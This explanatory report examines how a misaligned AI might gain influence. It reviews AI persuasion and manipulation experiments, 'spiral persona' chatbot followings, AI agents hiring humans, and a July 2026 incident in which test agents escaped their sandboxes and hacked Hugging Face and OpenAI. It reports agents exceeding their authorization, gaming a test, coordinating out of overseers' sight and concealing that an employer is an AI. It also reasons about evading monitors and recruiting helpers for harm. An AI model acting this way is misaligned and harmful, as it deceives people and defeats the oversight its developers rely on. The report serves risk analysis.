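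Conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 percentage points, and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed with the statement. The researchers estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points overall and by 26.5 points among those who had initially disagreed.

Extra training for persuasion increased the effect the most, by up to 51%. In the method that worked best, a second model rated 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn, and the AI sent the one predicted to persuade most. Better instructions increased the effect by up to 27%. Both figures are relative, so a 27% increase in an effect of 8 percentage points adds only about 2 percentage points.

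Giving the AI information about the person it was talking to added only 0.43 percentage points. Larger models were more persuasive, but the researchers estimated that a tenfold increase in scale beyond the leading models of the time would add only 1.59 points. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 added more than twice as much.

A small version of Meta's Llama model became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o once the second model chose its replies. The whole system was not small, though, because the second model was itself a version of GPT-4o. A misaligned AI with little computing power would therefore find the system harder to run on rented or stolen machines than the small Llama model alone.

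The most persuasive instruction was to use a lot of facts and evidence. Differences in the number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the versions of the AI. The AI also made more errors when it made more claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation and got 30% of them wrong. Across the project, it averaged about six claims per conversation and got 16% wrong.

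The errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion. One model made more false claims when the researchers told it to invent information, but it was no more persuasive. The errors may instead arise because a model that has to produce 22 facts in a few minutes runs out of facts it can state accurately. Lying therefore seems to give an AI no advantage in persuasion, but it doesn't seem to make the AI less persuasive either.

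About a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

Researchers disagree about how much conversation adds to persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that conversation with an AI was much more persuasive than a fixed message written by AI. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two smaller American studies in which neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. If the larger project is right, an AI that can only post messages to a crowd would be much less persuasive than one that can hold conversations.

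### Voters in three countries

Opinions about candidates may be harder to change than opinions about policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025). More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI before the 2024 presidential election, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same journal (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

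An AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, Polskie Radio reported. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. These shifts were about four times as large as those in earlier experiments on video advertisements, though the ratio is large partly because the advertisements had so little effect.

The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where about 1,500 and 2,100 people took part, according to Scientific American. The AI moved supporters of the opposing side in those countries by up to 10 points. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told AFP that about one in ten respondents switched when asked how they would vote if the election were held that day (The Star, *Studies*, 2025).

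The American voters probably moved less because they had spent years forming a view of Trump, and ten minutes of argument could add little. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. This could have made some of them wary and others more obliging.

### Persuasion and manipulation

These experiments measure how much people's opinions and actions changed, whatever methods the AI used. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons and leaves them free to weigh these up, as when an AI shows a voter the waiting times at her local hospital. Manipulation gets round their ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. An AI would be manipulating the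 voter if it told her that all her neighbours would despise her for voting the wrong way. Blackmail falls outside persuasion because it works by taking away the victim's acceptable choices, which the paper calls coercion.

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, investment and health. In each study, they gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy or steering people towards a risky fund. They told one version to use manipulative tactics, including guilt, fear and false urgency. They gave another version the goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone or make up facts. The control group read cards with one-sided arguments.

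In the policy studies, 30.3% of replies from the first version contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the second. Yet the two versions were equally successful at changing people's views on policy and getting them to sign a petition. In the investment and health studies, the manipulative version did better on some measures and no better on others.

Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to be persuaded when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to be persuaded when it made them doubt their surroundings or vilified opponents. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt mostly on people who were already resisting.

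The 8.8% figure is only weak evidence that the model tends to manipulate people, because the researchers had given it a hidden goal, although they hadn't told it to manipulate and its instructions ruled out deception. The similar success rates are a bigger problem for anyone guarding against a misaligned AI. A monitor that looks for threats and appeals to guilt would miss an AI that pursued a hidden goal with ordinary arguments, and on policy questions that AI would be just as persuasive.

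### Signatures and donations

A change of opinion does little harm if nobody acts on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Their two studies collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates. After conversations averaging seven minutes, the share of participants who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the control group in the first study and 19.7 points higher in the second.

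The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These figures are based on only 15 versions of the AI in one study and eight in the other, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. But the results for individual strategies fit the same pattern. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get a signature, with an effect of 16.2 percentage points. An AI that could combine all the strategies, including appealing to emotion and helping people plan what to do, had an effect of 23.7 points.

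The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but it won signatures mainly from people who already supported it. So it was often prompting sympathisers to act, which is probably easier than converting opponents. A misaligned AI that wanted a crowd outside a government building could look for people who were already angry.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI with professional persuaders. Nineteen canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 conversations each, argued for policies in typed chats. They moved opinions by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI's effect was 5.9 points larger. The canvassers had a week to prepare and could win up to £1,000, but the people they were trying to persuade could not see or hear them.

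The same paper contains the Save the Children experiment mentioned earlier, with its £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. When the researchers gave participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. An effect that doesn't last is enough for a fundraiser who collects on the day, but it would be of little use to an AI trying to build lasting support for a cause.

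### Superpersuasion

Some writers worry about superpersuasion, the ability to persuade far better than any human. In the strongest versions, an AI could talk almost anyone into almost anything, and so would need little else to take power. Some accounts of a single superintelligent AI assume something close to this.

The AI in the June 2026 paper beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 pp, even though they had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. After 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, it still beat them by 4.1 pp. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

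However, this advantage seems to come from how fast the AI writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from 37 per conversation to about 12.

This kind of advantage is limited by how fast people can read. It might also be smaller on the phone, where 294 words take about two minutes to say. Making models larger added little persuasiveness in the 2025 experiments, which is another reason to doubt that persuasiveness will keep rising steeply, although better training could still add a good deal. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also mention theories that people can be persuaded only so far, however skilled the persuader is.

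On this evidence, AI is already superhuman at persuasion in typed conversation, but its advantage is more like that of a very good debater with a research staff than a power to control minds. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

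These experiments don't rule out superpersuasion in future systems. In them, the AI talked for a few minutes to a stranger who had no particular reason to care. An AI that had known someone for a year, controlled most of what they read and could arrange for other people to agree with it would have other means of influence, and nobody has measured how effective those would be.

### Conversations nobody paid for

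These experiments share some limits. The researchers paid participants to talk to the AI, so participants could not simply ignore it, and they heard only one side of the argument. Most gave their final opinion within minutes of the AI's last message, when its arguments were fresh and they may have wanted to seem open-minded. Much of the effect had disappeared in follow-ups months later, but some remained, so a wish to seem open-minded is unlikely to explain all of it.

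Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, dealt with some of these problems by building their own general-purpose chatbot. More than 3,000 American voters used it for ordinary tasks for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, it secretly argued against some users' views on a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The researchers still paid people to use the chatbot, but let them choose what to talk about.

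This is the closest published test of what a popular assistant with a hidden political aim could do, and the effect was very small. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved users by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by an estimated 1 percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero. Support changed by 21 percentage points in another group, who used a normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

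The chatbot in the hidden campaign had trouble finding openings to mention basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. When it did raise the subject, it usually wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users who gave it more openings were no more persuaded, so making such brief remarks more often might not have helped.

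Some users also noticed the bias. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. If an AI pushed harder, more people would presumably notice, and outside researchers could detect the bias by asking it the same questions every week.

One reason to doubt that AI will change many votes is that few people discuss elections with it. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that only 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms, were about elections or voting. About 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. People who discuss politics with a chatbot are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change. Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely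 to have a significant effect on election results soon. He is more worried about a gradual loss of trust in institutions.

Competition should weaken the effects further. In a real campaign, a voter who hears an AI's argument may soon hear the reply from a neighbour, and if both parties have equally good AIs, much of the effect may cancel out. Party loyalty is another obstacle. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

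Warnings may also help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) report two studies with 3,208 people. AI changed people's minds less if they had first read a short notice explaining that someone can instruct a chatbot to persuade, and that its answers may then be biased or selective. Research that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite has not found this effect from merely labelling a message as AI-generated.

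The best reply to the sceptics is that some people now ask AI for political advice without being paid or asked to, so the long, one-sided conversations in the experiments are less artificial than they look. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Democrat in Los Angeles who asked Claude how to vote strategically in the mayoral primary to stop a Republican from getting through. Claude told her which of two Democrats to support. Someone like her gives the AI her full attention, tells it what she cares about and wants a recommendation.

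Such people are a small share of users but could still be numerous. Suppose an assistant has 100 million conversations a week with Americans. If the shares are the same as for Claude, 510,000 of these are about elections and 10,000 ask for a voting recommendation. Interest also rises near a vote. In states with primaries in May 2026, the share of Claude conversations about politics rose about 20%, according to Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*. But only 3% of political conversations ended in advice, and most people wanted an explanation.

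### The arithmetic of a close election

Persuasion could do national-level harm most directly by changing the result of an election. A simple calculation shows what this would take:

votes switched = opposing voters reached × share who switch × share of switches that last

Each switched vote narrows the gap between the candidates by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. Suppose 5 million people vote in an American state and the winner leads by 25,000 votes, or 0.5% of the total. The AI would have to switch just over 12,500 votes to change the result. The table compares an AI that openly argues with strangers in the month before the election with one that secretly steers the users of a popular assistant.

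| | Open conversations | Hidden steering |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing voters reached | 200,000 (assumed) | 1,000,000 (assumed) |
| Share who switch | 5% (assumed, half the rate in Canada and Poland) | 1% (estimate from Velez and colleagues) |
| Share of switches that last until the vote | 40% (based on the 2025 British experiments) | 100% (assumed, as the steering never stops) |
| Votes switched | 4,000 | 10,000 |
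| Reduction in the gap | 8,000 | 20,000 |

Neither AI changes the result, but the one that uses hidden steering comes closer. It has a weaker effect on each person but reaches five times as many people, who are already using the product.

To close the gap by open conversation, the AI would have to talk with 625,000 opposing voters. About 2.5 million people voted for the other candidate, so one in four would have to agree to a full political conversation with a stranger. If only one in 50 were willing, the AI could contact every opposing voter and still have only 50,000 conversations, enough to switch 1,000 votes.

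An AI using hidden steering would need 1.25 million opposing voters among its users, which is possible for a very popular assistant. But the 1% in the table is highly uncertain, with a statistical range from −1.6% to 3.7%. The AI might switch no votes at all, or it might switch 37,000 at the top of that range and easily change the result. The estimate also comes from a question about basic income, and people may change their minds about that more easily than about a candidate. An AI might do better by saving its arguments for the last few days before the vote. In the same experiment, the effect was about three times as large among people whose conversations gave the AI an opening to raise the subject in the day before the final survey, though Velez and colleagues warn that this comparison does not prove cause and effect.

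Money would be a minor obstacle. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that AI could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, including the cost of getting their attention, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. At those prices, persuading 12,500 voters would cost $600,000 to $925,000, which a misaligned AI might raise by fraud. The cost per voter would probably rise as the AI ran out of people who were easy to reach. Chen, Kalla and colleagues concluded that chatbots were not yet a substantial threat to democracies, mainly because reaching people on a large scale was difficult.

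An AI could also get its candidate's existing supporters to vote, rather than converting opponents. Each extra voter narrows the gap by only one vote, so the AI would need just over 25,000. The petition studies suggest AI is good at moving sympathisers to act, but voting takes more effort than filling in a form, and those studies did not measure turnout.

The calculation ignores the other side, which would be trying to win the same votes. It also assumes a close election. If the lead were 5%, the AI would need to switch ten times as many votes.

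### Moving a population and moving one person

AI is already persuasive enough in conversation to shift opinion across a population by a few points. Reaching enough people and keeping the campaign going are harder. The AI needs hundreds of thousands of people who are willing to listen, and it must continue until the vote without the platform, the developer or the opposing campaign exposing it. An AI inside a popular assistant would already have that audience, but one running on stolen servers would have to build its own, and would face the same problems with fake accounts and indifferent strangers as any other influence operation.

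Persuading one chosen person to do something drastic is a different task from winning votes in an election. Suppose an AI needs a particular technician to switch off a safety system. Lowering his opinion of safety rules from 80 to 70 out of 100 would not get him to do it. In an election, the AI can fail to persuade 95 people in 100 and still gain five votes, but it may also fail to persuade the technician, and he may report the attempt.

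An average effect doesn't show how many people are open to extreme requests. A shift of 10 percentage points could mean that everyone moved a little and nobody came close to doing anything dangerous, or that a few people changed completely. The experiments also show little about what an AI could do with more time. Personal information added less than half a percentage point in a short argument about policy, but it might matter much more over months of friendship, when an AI could learn what a person is ashamed of or whom they resent. It also matters less that persuasion fades if the AI needs only a single act, such as a technician flipping a switch, because the person has to stay persuaded only until the act is done.

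The large experiments measure the first kind of persuasion, the shift across a population. Participants were asked to give up, at most, a bonus of a few pounds.

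## Winning devoted followers and paid helpers

People who work for a remote-only AI give it physical access and a legal identity. They can carry a parcel, sign a lease, pass a bank's identity check or walk into a server room, and a technician can reach physical switches.

An AI could get someone's help by blackmailing them, paying them, deceiving them or winning their devotion. A paid helper may not mind working for an AI, but will usually refuse to commit a serious crime or demand far more money for it. A deceived helper may commit a crime for very little money, but only until they work out what they are doing. A devoted follower may know exactly what they are doing and keep helping without pay. Devotion would therefore be most useful to an AI planning serious harm, though it is also the hardest to produce on purpose.

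### Spiral personas

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, is the fullest account of people working for chatbots out of devotion. Lopez describes "spiral personas", characters that a chatbot takes on in long conversations. These personas usually claim to be self-aware and write at great length about spirals and "recursion". Lopez found them by reading hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and pieced together their typical history.

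In April 2025, a user of GPT-4o, then the most widely used ChatGPT model, reports having "awakened" their AI. In May, the user introduces the persona on Reddit and posts its manifesto. By June, the two have a project, which usually involves one or more of these activities:

- spreading "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots;
- saving "spores", which are files that allow a persona to reappear in a new chat or on another company's model;
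- setting up forums, chat servers and websites;
- publishing manifestos, many of them explicitly meant to end up in the training data of future models;
- campaigning for AI rights.

By midsummer, some users were pasting in the AI's words without adding any of their own, so two chatbots were in effect talking to each other through their users. In one exchange, the chatbots switched to base64, a simple encoding that people can't read at a glance. Lopez decoded it and found, among other things, a commitment to non-violence. Some personas wrote plans for replacing human civilisation, which Lopez found very silly.

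The followers' biggest success came in August 2025. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 7 August, and many users grieved as if a friend had died. After a campaign, the company brought the model back within days. Lopez wonders whether it was luck that the model inspired this campaign. However, many of the protesters may simply have been customers who preferred the old product. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

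Lopez went looking for these cases, gives no count of them and found few full transcripts. Lopez also had no comparison group, so the apparent risk factors (heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism) are only impressions. The timing is better evidence. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, just after an update to GPT-4o on 27 March. A change in the model explains that rise better than a sudden change in its users.

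### Whether the personas had an aim

Some of this looks like planning, because the same themes appeared among users who seemed not to have copied one another, and the AI often suggested moving its persona to another company's model. Lopez takes seriously the possibility that the personas were deliberately preparing the way for a more capable successor, but thinks it more likely that most spread without a plan. On this view, they resemble biological parasites, which harm their hosts without meaning to. The personas spread through texts that happen to make people share them, while other texts disappear.

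A still simpler explanation is that users and models drew each other into a shared delusion. A model that tends to agree with its user will answer a mystical question in the same terms. The user takes the answer as a sign and asks for more. ChatGPT's memory of past chats, which OpenAI introduced in April 2025, then carries the persona into the next conversation. The same themes can recur without the personas sharing a goal, because people talking to the same model will get similar answers. Lopez also found a few personas that opposed "spiralism", and they seemed only to mirror their users' opinions.

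A commenter on Lopez's post objected to the word "parasite", arguing that someone who believes a conscious being is in trouble would naturally post strange texts to help it, so the behaviour may be misguided altruism. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a text that infects people without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that altruism was only part of the motive, because the AI had also given many users an inflated sense of their own importance.

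These explanations differ a great deal on how inclined chatbots are to recruit people, but much less on how able they are to do it. Whether or not the chatbots had an aim, they got strangers to do months of unpaid work on their behalf. That work was legal, though, and most of it could be done from home. If the personas mostly followed their users' existing interests, an AI with its own agenda would find it harder to lead the same people towards something they didn't already want.

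Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, shows the risk of reading too much into such texts. In early 2026, posts there that seemed to show AIs becoming conscious made international headlines. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most popular screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site. Anyone with an API key, a password for programs, could post as any registered agent. Chatbots did clearly write most of the spiral texts, but people chose which ones to publish.

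### Delusion and attachment in numbers

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) has the best figures on how many people might be open to this kind of influence. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that these shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users.

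The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused any of this, because people with psychosis use chatbots too. OpenAI also warns that these conversations are so rare that small changes in method can greatly change the estimates, and that it has to accept some false alarms when detecting them. Even so, ChatGPT probably has a large number of strongly attached users, and it is only one product.

OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians and trained GPT-5 to avoid affirming delusions and to encourage relationships with real people. It added reminders to take breaks, began sending sensitive conversations to safer models, and made emotional reliance part of its standard tests for new models. OpenAI estimates that, in real use, an October 2025 update cut undesirable responses by 65% in conversations about severe mental illness and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance.

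Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found smaller improvements, of 39% and 42%, and they disagreed about a quarter of the time. In August, OpenAI had said that its safeguards were weaker in long conversations, which is where attachment develops. The company later reported over 95% reliability in a test of long conversations, but that test covered self-harm and suicide, not attachment.

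If one in a hundred of those 1.2 million attached users were willing to run errands for the chatbot, that would be 12,000 people, slightly more than the Japanese membership of Aum Shinrikyo, the religious group that attacked the Tokyo underground in 1995. Aum, however, also had substantial resources besides its members.

### What Aum Shinrikyo needed

Shoko Asahara started Aum as a yoga school in 1984. By 1995, it had about 10,000 members in Japan and many more in Russia. More than a thousand lived in its communes, and many had handed over their property. Estimates of its wealth range from several hundred million dollars to $1 billion. Aum had land, companies that could buy chemicals and equipment, and legal status as a religion, which made the police reluctant to interfere.

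Aum also recruited science graduates. From 1990, Seiichi Endo, who had studied biology at graduate level, led attempts to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but all of them failed. Masami Tsuchiya, a chemist with a master's degree, then worked on sarin, a nerve agent. The group spent an estimated $30 million on its chemical weapons and built a factory to make sarin by the tonne, but the factory never worked properly. In June 1994, Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people.

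On 20 March 1995, expecting a police raid, Aum used a hastily made and impure batch of sarin on five Tokyo underground trains. The attack killed 14 people, including a woman who died of her injuries in 2020, and injured about 6,000. This was serious harm by most standards, but much less than Aum had prepared for. It came more than ten years after the group's founding and five years after its first attempts with biological weapons.

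A chatbot's 12,000 devotees would have no common leader unless one AI controlled all their conversations. They would live apart from one another, among relatives and colleagues who might notice a change. Asahara, by contrast, could isolate his followers in communes, and the group murdered some people who tried to leave or opposed it. An AI might be able to replace some of the scientists' knowledge, but not the land, the factory or the people willing to work with a poison that could kill them. A company such as OpenAI, which already scans conversations for signs of attachment, could also look for signs of a plot, but it could do nothing about a persona on a freely downloadable model running on a follower's own computer.

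Even groups with devoted members, money and a compound hardly ever attempt mass murder. Of the thousands of new religious movements since 1945, only a handful have deliberately attacked the public. In 1984, followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated restaurant food in Oregon with salmonella to influence a local election. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody. Most members of Aum knew nothing about its weapons. An AI trying to build a murderous group would have to find the few people willing to kill without alarming the others, any of whom could go to the police.

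### AI agents as employers

Hiring people is much easier for an AI than founding a cult. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that an AI agent called Luna hired two full-time workers at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. The startup Andon Labs had rented the shop and given Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna posted the jobs, interviewed candidates by phone and chose whom to hire.

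Luna did not always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Its reason was that telling them would "likely deter good applicants". It offered some people work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes.

Luna was less impressive as a boss. It wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it. One worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. It also chose someone in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront. When two doctors came to buy mugs, Luna was offline, and the employee on duty wasn't authorized to take payment.

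Andon Labs signed the lease and legally employs the workers, whose pay is guaranteed whatever Luna does. Luna therefore made hiring decisions without needing an employer's legal identity. A misaligned AI acting alone would have to get such an identity by fraud or through a person willing to act as its front.

AI agents have also brought people together without paying them. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how 23 people came to a San Francisco park in June 2025 to celebrate an interactive story that five AI models had written. The agents had hoped for 100. They built a sign-up form, advertised on Twitter and found a volunteer host there. They also negotiated for a venue with a budget one of them had invented, and spent four days looking for a list of 93 contacts that had never existed. The human organisers eventually told them to stop looking for a venue and choose a park. The guests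 knew that AIs had invited them, and many probably came for that reason. The agents used models from 2025, so their mistakes are weak evidence of what current models would get wrong.

### Humans for hire

Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to hire people through RentAHuman, a marketplace built for them. Agents can post jobs, pick workers and pay them through an escrow account, which holds the money until the job is finished. The site advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles.

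There were far more workers than jobs. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered to work for $5 an hour and heard from no bots. He then applied for jobs, and an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic for an AI startup. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. After two days he had earned nothing. According to Futurism's *Liberation Day*, the typical job a few weeks later was holding a sign in public, and one man in Tokyo held a sign saying that an AI had hired him to hold it.

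*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 jobs publicly listed on the site on 20 February. Software had posted 99 of them. People can use the same channels, so this doesn't prove that an AI made the decisions, but one account posted 20 jobs with a typical gap of 28 seconds. The median pay was $25 per worker. One account asked for someone to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another wrote "I need a body" and offered $90 for the design of a robot shell.

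Few of these jobs seem to have led to work. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no hired worker. One researcher applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent proof, but never heard back.

By 31 May, RentAHuman had more listings, but few were presented as coming from an AI. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) studied 779 job listings, all but one from RentAHuman, and found 72 with a label naming an agent or bot. Three-quarters of these required something in the physical world, compared with 45% of those labelled as human. But the 72 came from only 20 account names, nobody had verified the labels, and 30 of the listings were for research fieldwork. Of two rival sites, one had a single listing and the other had none.

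Human recruiters have already paid strangers online to commit serious crimes. In 2024, the Russian mercenary group Wagner used Telegram to recruit a young British man, who arranged for others to burn down a London warehouse holding aid for Ukraine. The police caught them, but the recruiters never had to enter Britain. An AI with money could presumably do the same if it could tell willing criminals from undercover police officers.

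### Errands with a hidden purpose

RentAHuman is also well suited to deceiving helpers, because workers see the task but not the reason for it. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 300 of the 303 listings described the poster as human, including every job posted through the channels meant for software. One automated system posted seven jobs asking workers to phone a public library, ask set questions and send the answers to a computer program. Another listing asked a worker to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them. The researchers don't know what these jobs were for, and the workers had no way of knowing.

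Some listings were more obviously suspect, offering money to open email accounts in bulk or $60 an hour to impersonate a software engineer in job interviews. Seven simple filters would have caught 52 listings, with only one false alarm, but the site was not using such filters at the time. The filters would be less useful against an AI that divided a harmful plan into errands that each looked innocent.

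People have killed without realising it. In 2017, two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. Both said they thought they were taking part in a prank for a television programme. But North Korean agents had met the women in person, rehearsed the prank with them and brought the poison. An AI using this trick would still need somebody to make and deliver the weapon, and it would be very hard to deceive that person about what the weapon was.

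### The bar for each kind of helper

| Helper | What AI has obtained so far | What national-level harm would require |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | Shop work; offers of deliveries and other errands | People with rare skills or access who will commit a serious crime and keep quiet, and money the AI controls |
| Deceived | Applicants who did not know their interviewer was an AI | Errands that seem innocent separately, do great damage together, and are over before anyone becomes suspicious |
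| Devoted | Online communities, manifestos and campaigns | A disciplined group that pools money and skills, accepts killing and stays secret for years |

AI agents have recruited paid helpers, but only for harmless tasks. They have also recruited helpers for harmless tasks through deception, if failing to mention that the boss is an AI counts as deception. Chatbots have attracted devoted followers who do things for them, but there is no documented case of an AI deliberately building a following and then directing it towards the AI's own goals.

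Paid help is probably the closest of these routes to serious harm, because an AI needs only a few suitable people and does not have to change anyone's beliefs. In the clearest case of an AI hiring staff, a company provided the money and the legal identity. An AI without such a backer would first need someone to act for it under their own name, perhaps by registering a company and opening a bank account. That person could believe they were working for an ordinary foreign client, and everyone hired afterwards would have a contract that named a human employer.

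## AI agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026

An AI that can break into a computer may not need to hire, persuade or threaten anyone. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation.

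OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. The same day, researchers from METR and another AI safety group, Redwood Research, published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received records of about 1,300 agents, including their written reasoning. OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July and could remove confidential details. The records were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them.

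### A test with impossible tasks

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can hack. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. To see the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that it never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

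Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer with no direct internet access. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but all their sandboxes could reach a shared server that supplied software.

The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some may just be very hard, but the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be hacked in the intended way. Many agents given an impossible task began looking for a way to cheat.

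OpenAI had several warnings. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on the shared server asking other agents for a missing file, and others began leaving notes too. By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a group of agents using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

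On 4 July, the agents' traffic overwhelmed the server and put it out of action. Staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator access. They rebuilt the server, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or grasp its significance.

### From the message board to Hugging Face

Early on 8 July, agents were on the internet again. That evening, an agent with an impossible task wrote a request for help as the name of a folder on the shared server, where other agents could read it. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

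On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face users' access keys in a public dataset and shared them. The next morning, the same agent discovered how to upload a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal other files. The agents combined leaked keys with previously unknown software flaws, and in under 13 hours they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

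The agents ran commands on 41 servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained keys to Hugging Face's internal network and its staff messaging system. One agent proposed a change to private source code, but the proposal was closed and never became part of the product. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

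The agents broke into OpenAI too. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the shared server, and used them to regain administrator access to it. That day, agents also gained control of a group of OpenAI's research servers and read 956 of the company's secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Some of these belonged to its security monitoring system. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or the operation of its products.

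### Why the agents wanted to get in

In its first account, dated 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and had broken in to get the answers to the test. The outside investigators found that many of the agents already had the answers and had broken in for a stranger reason.

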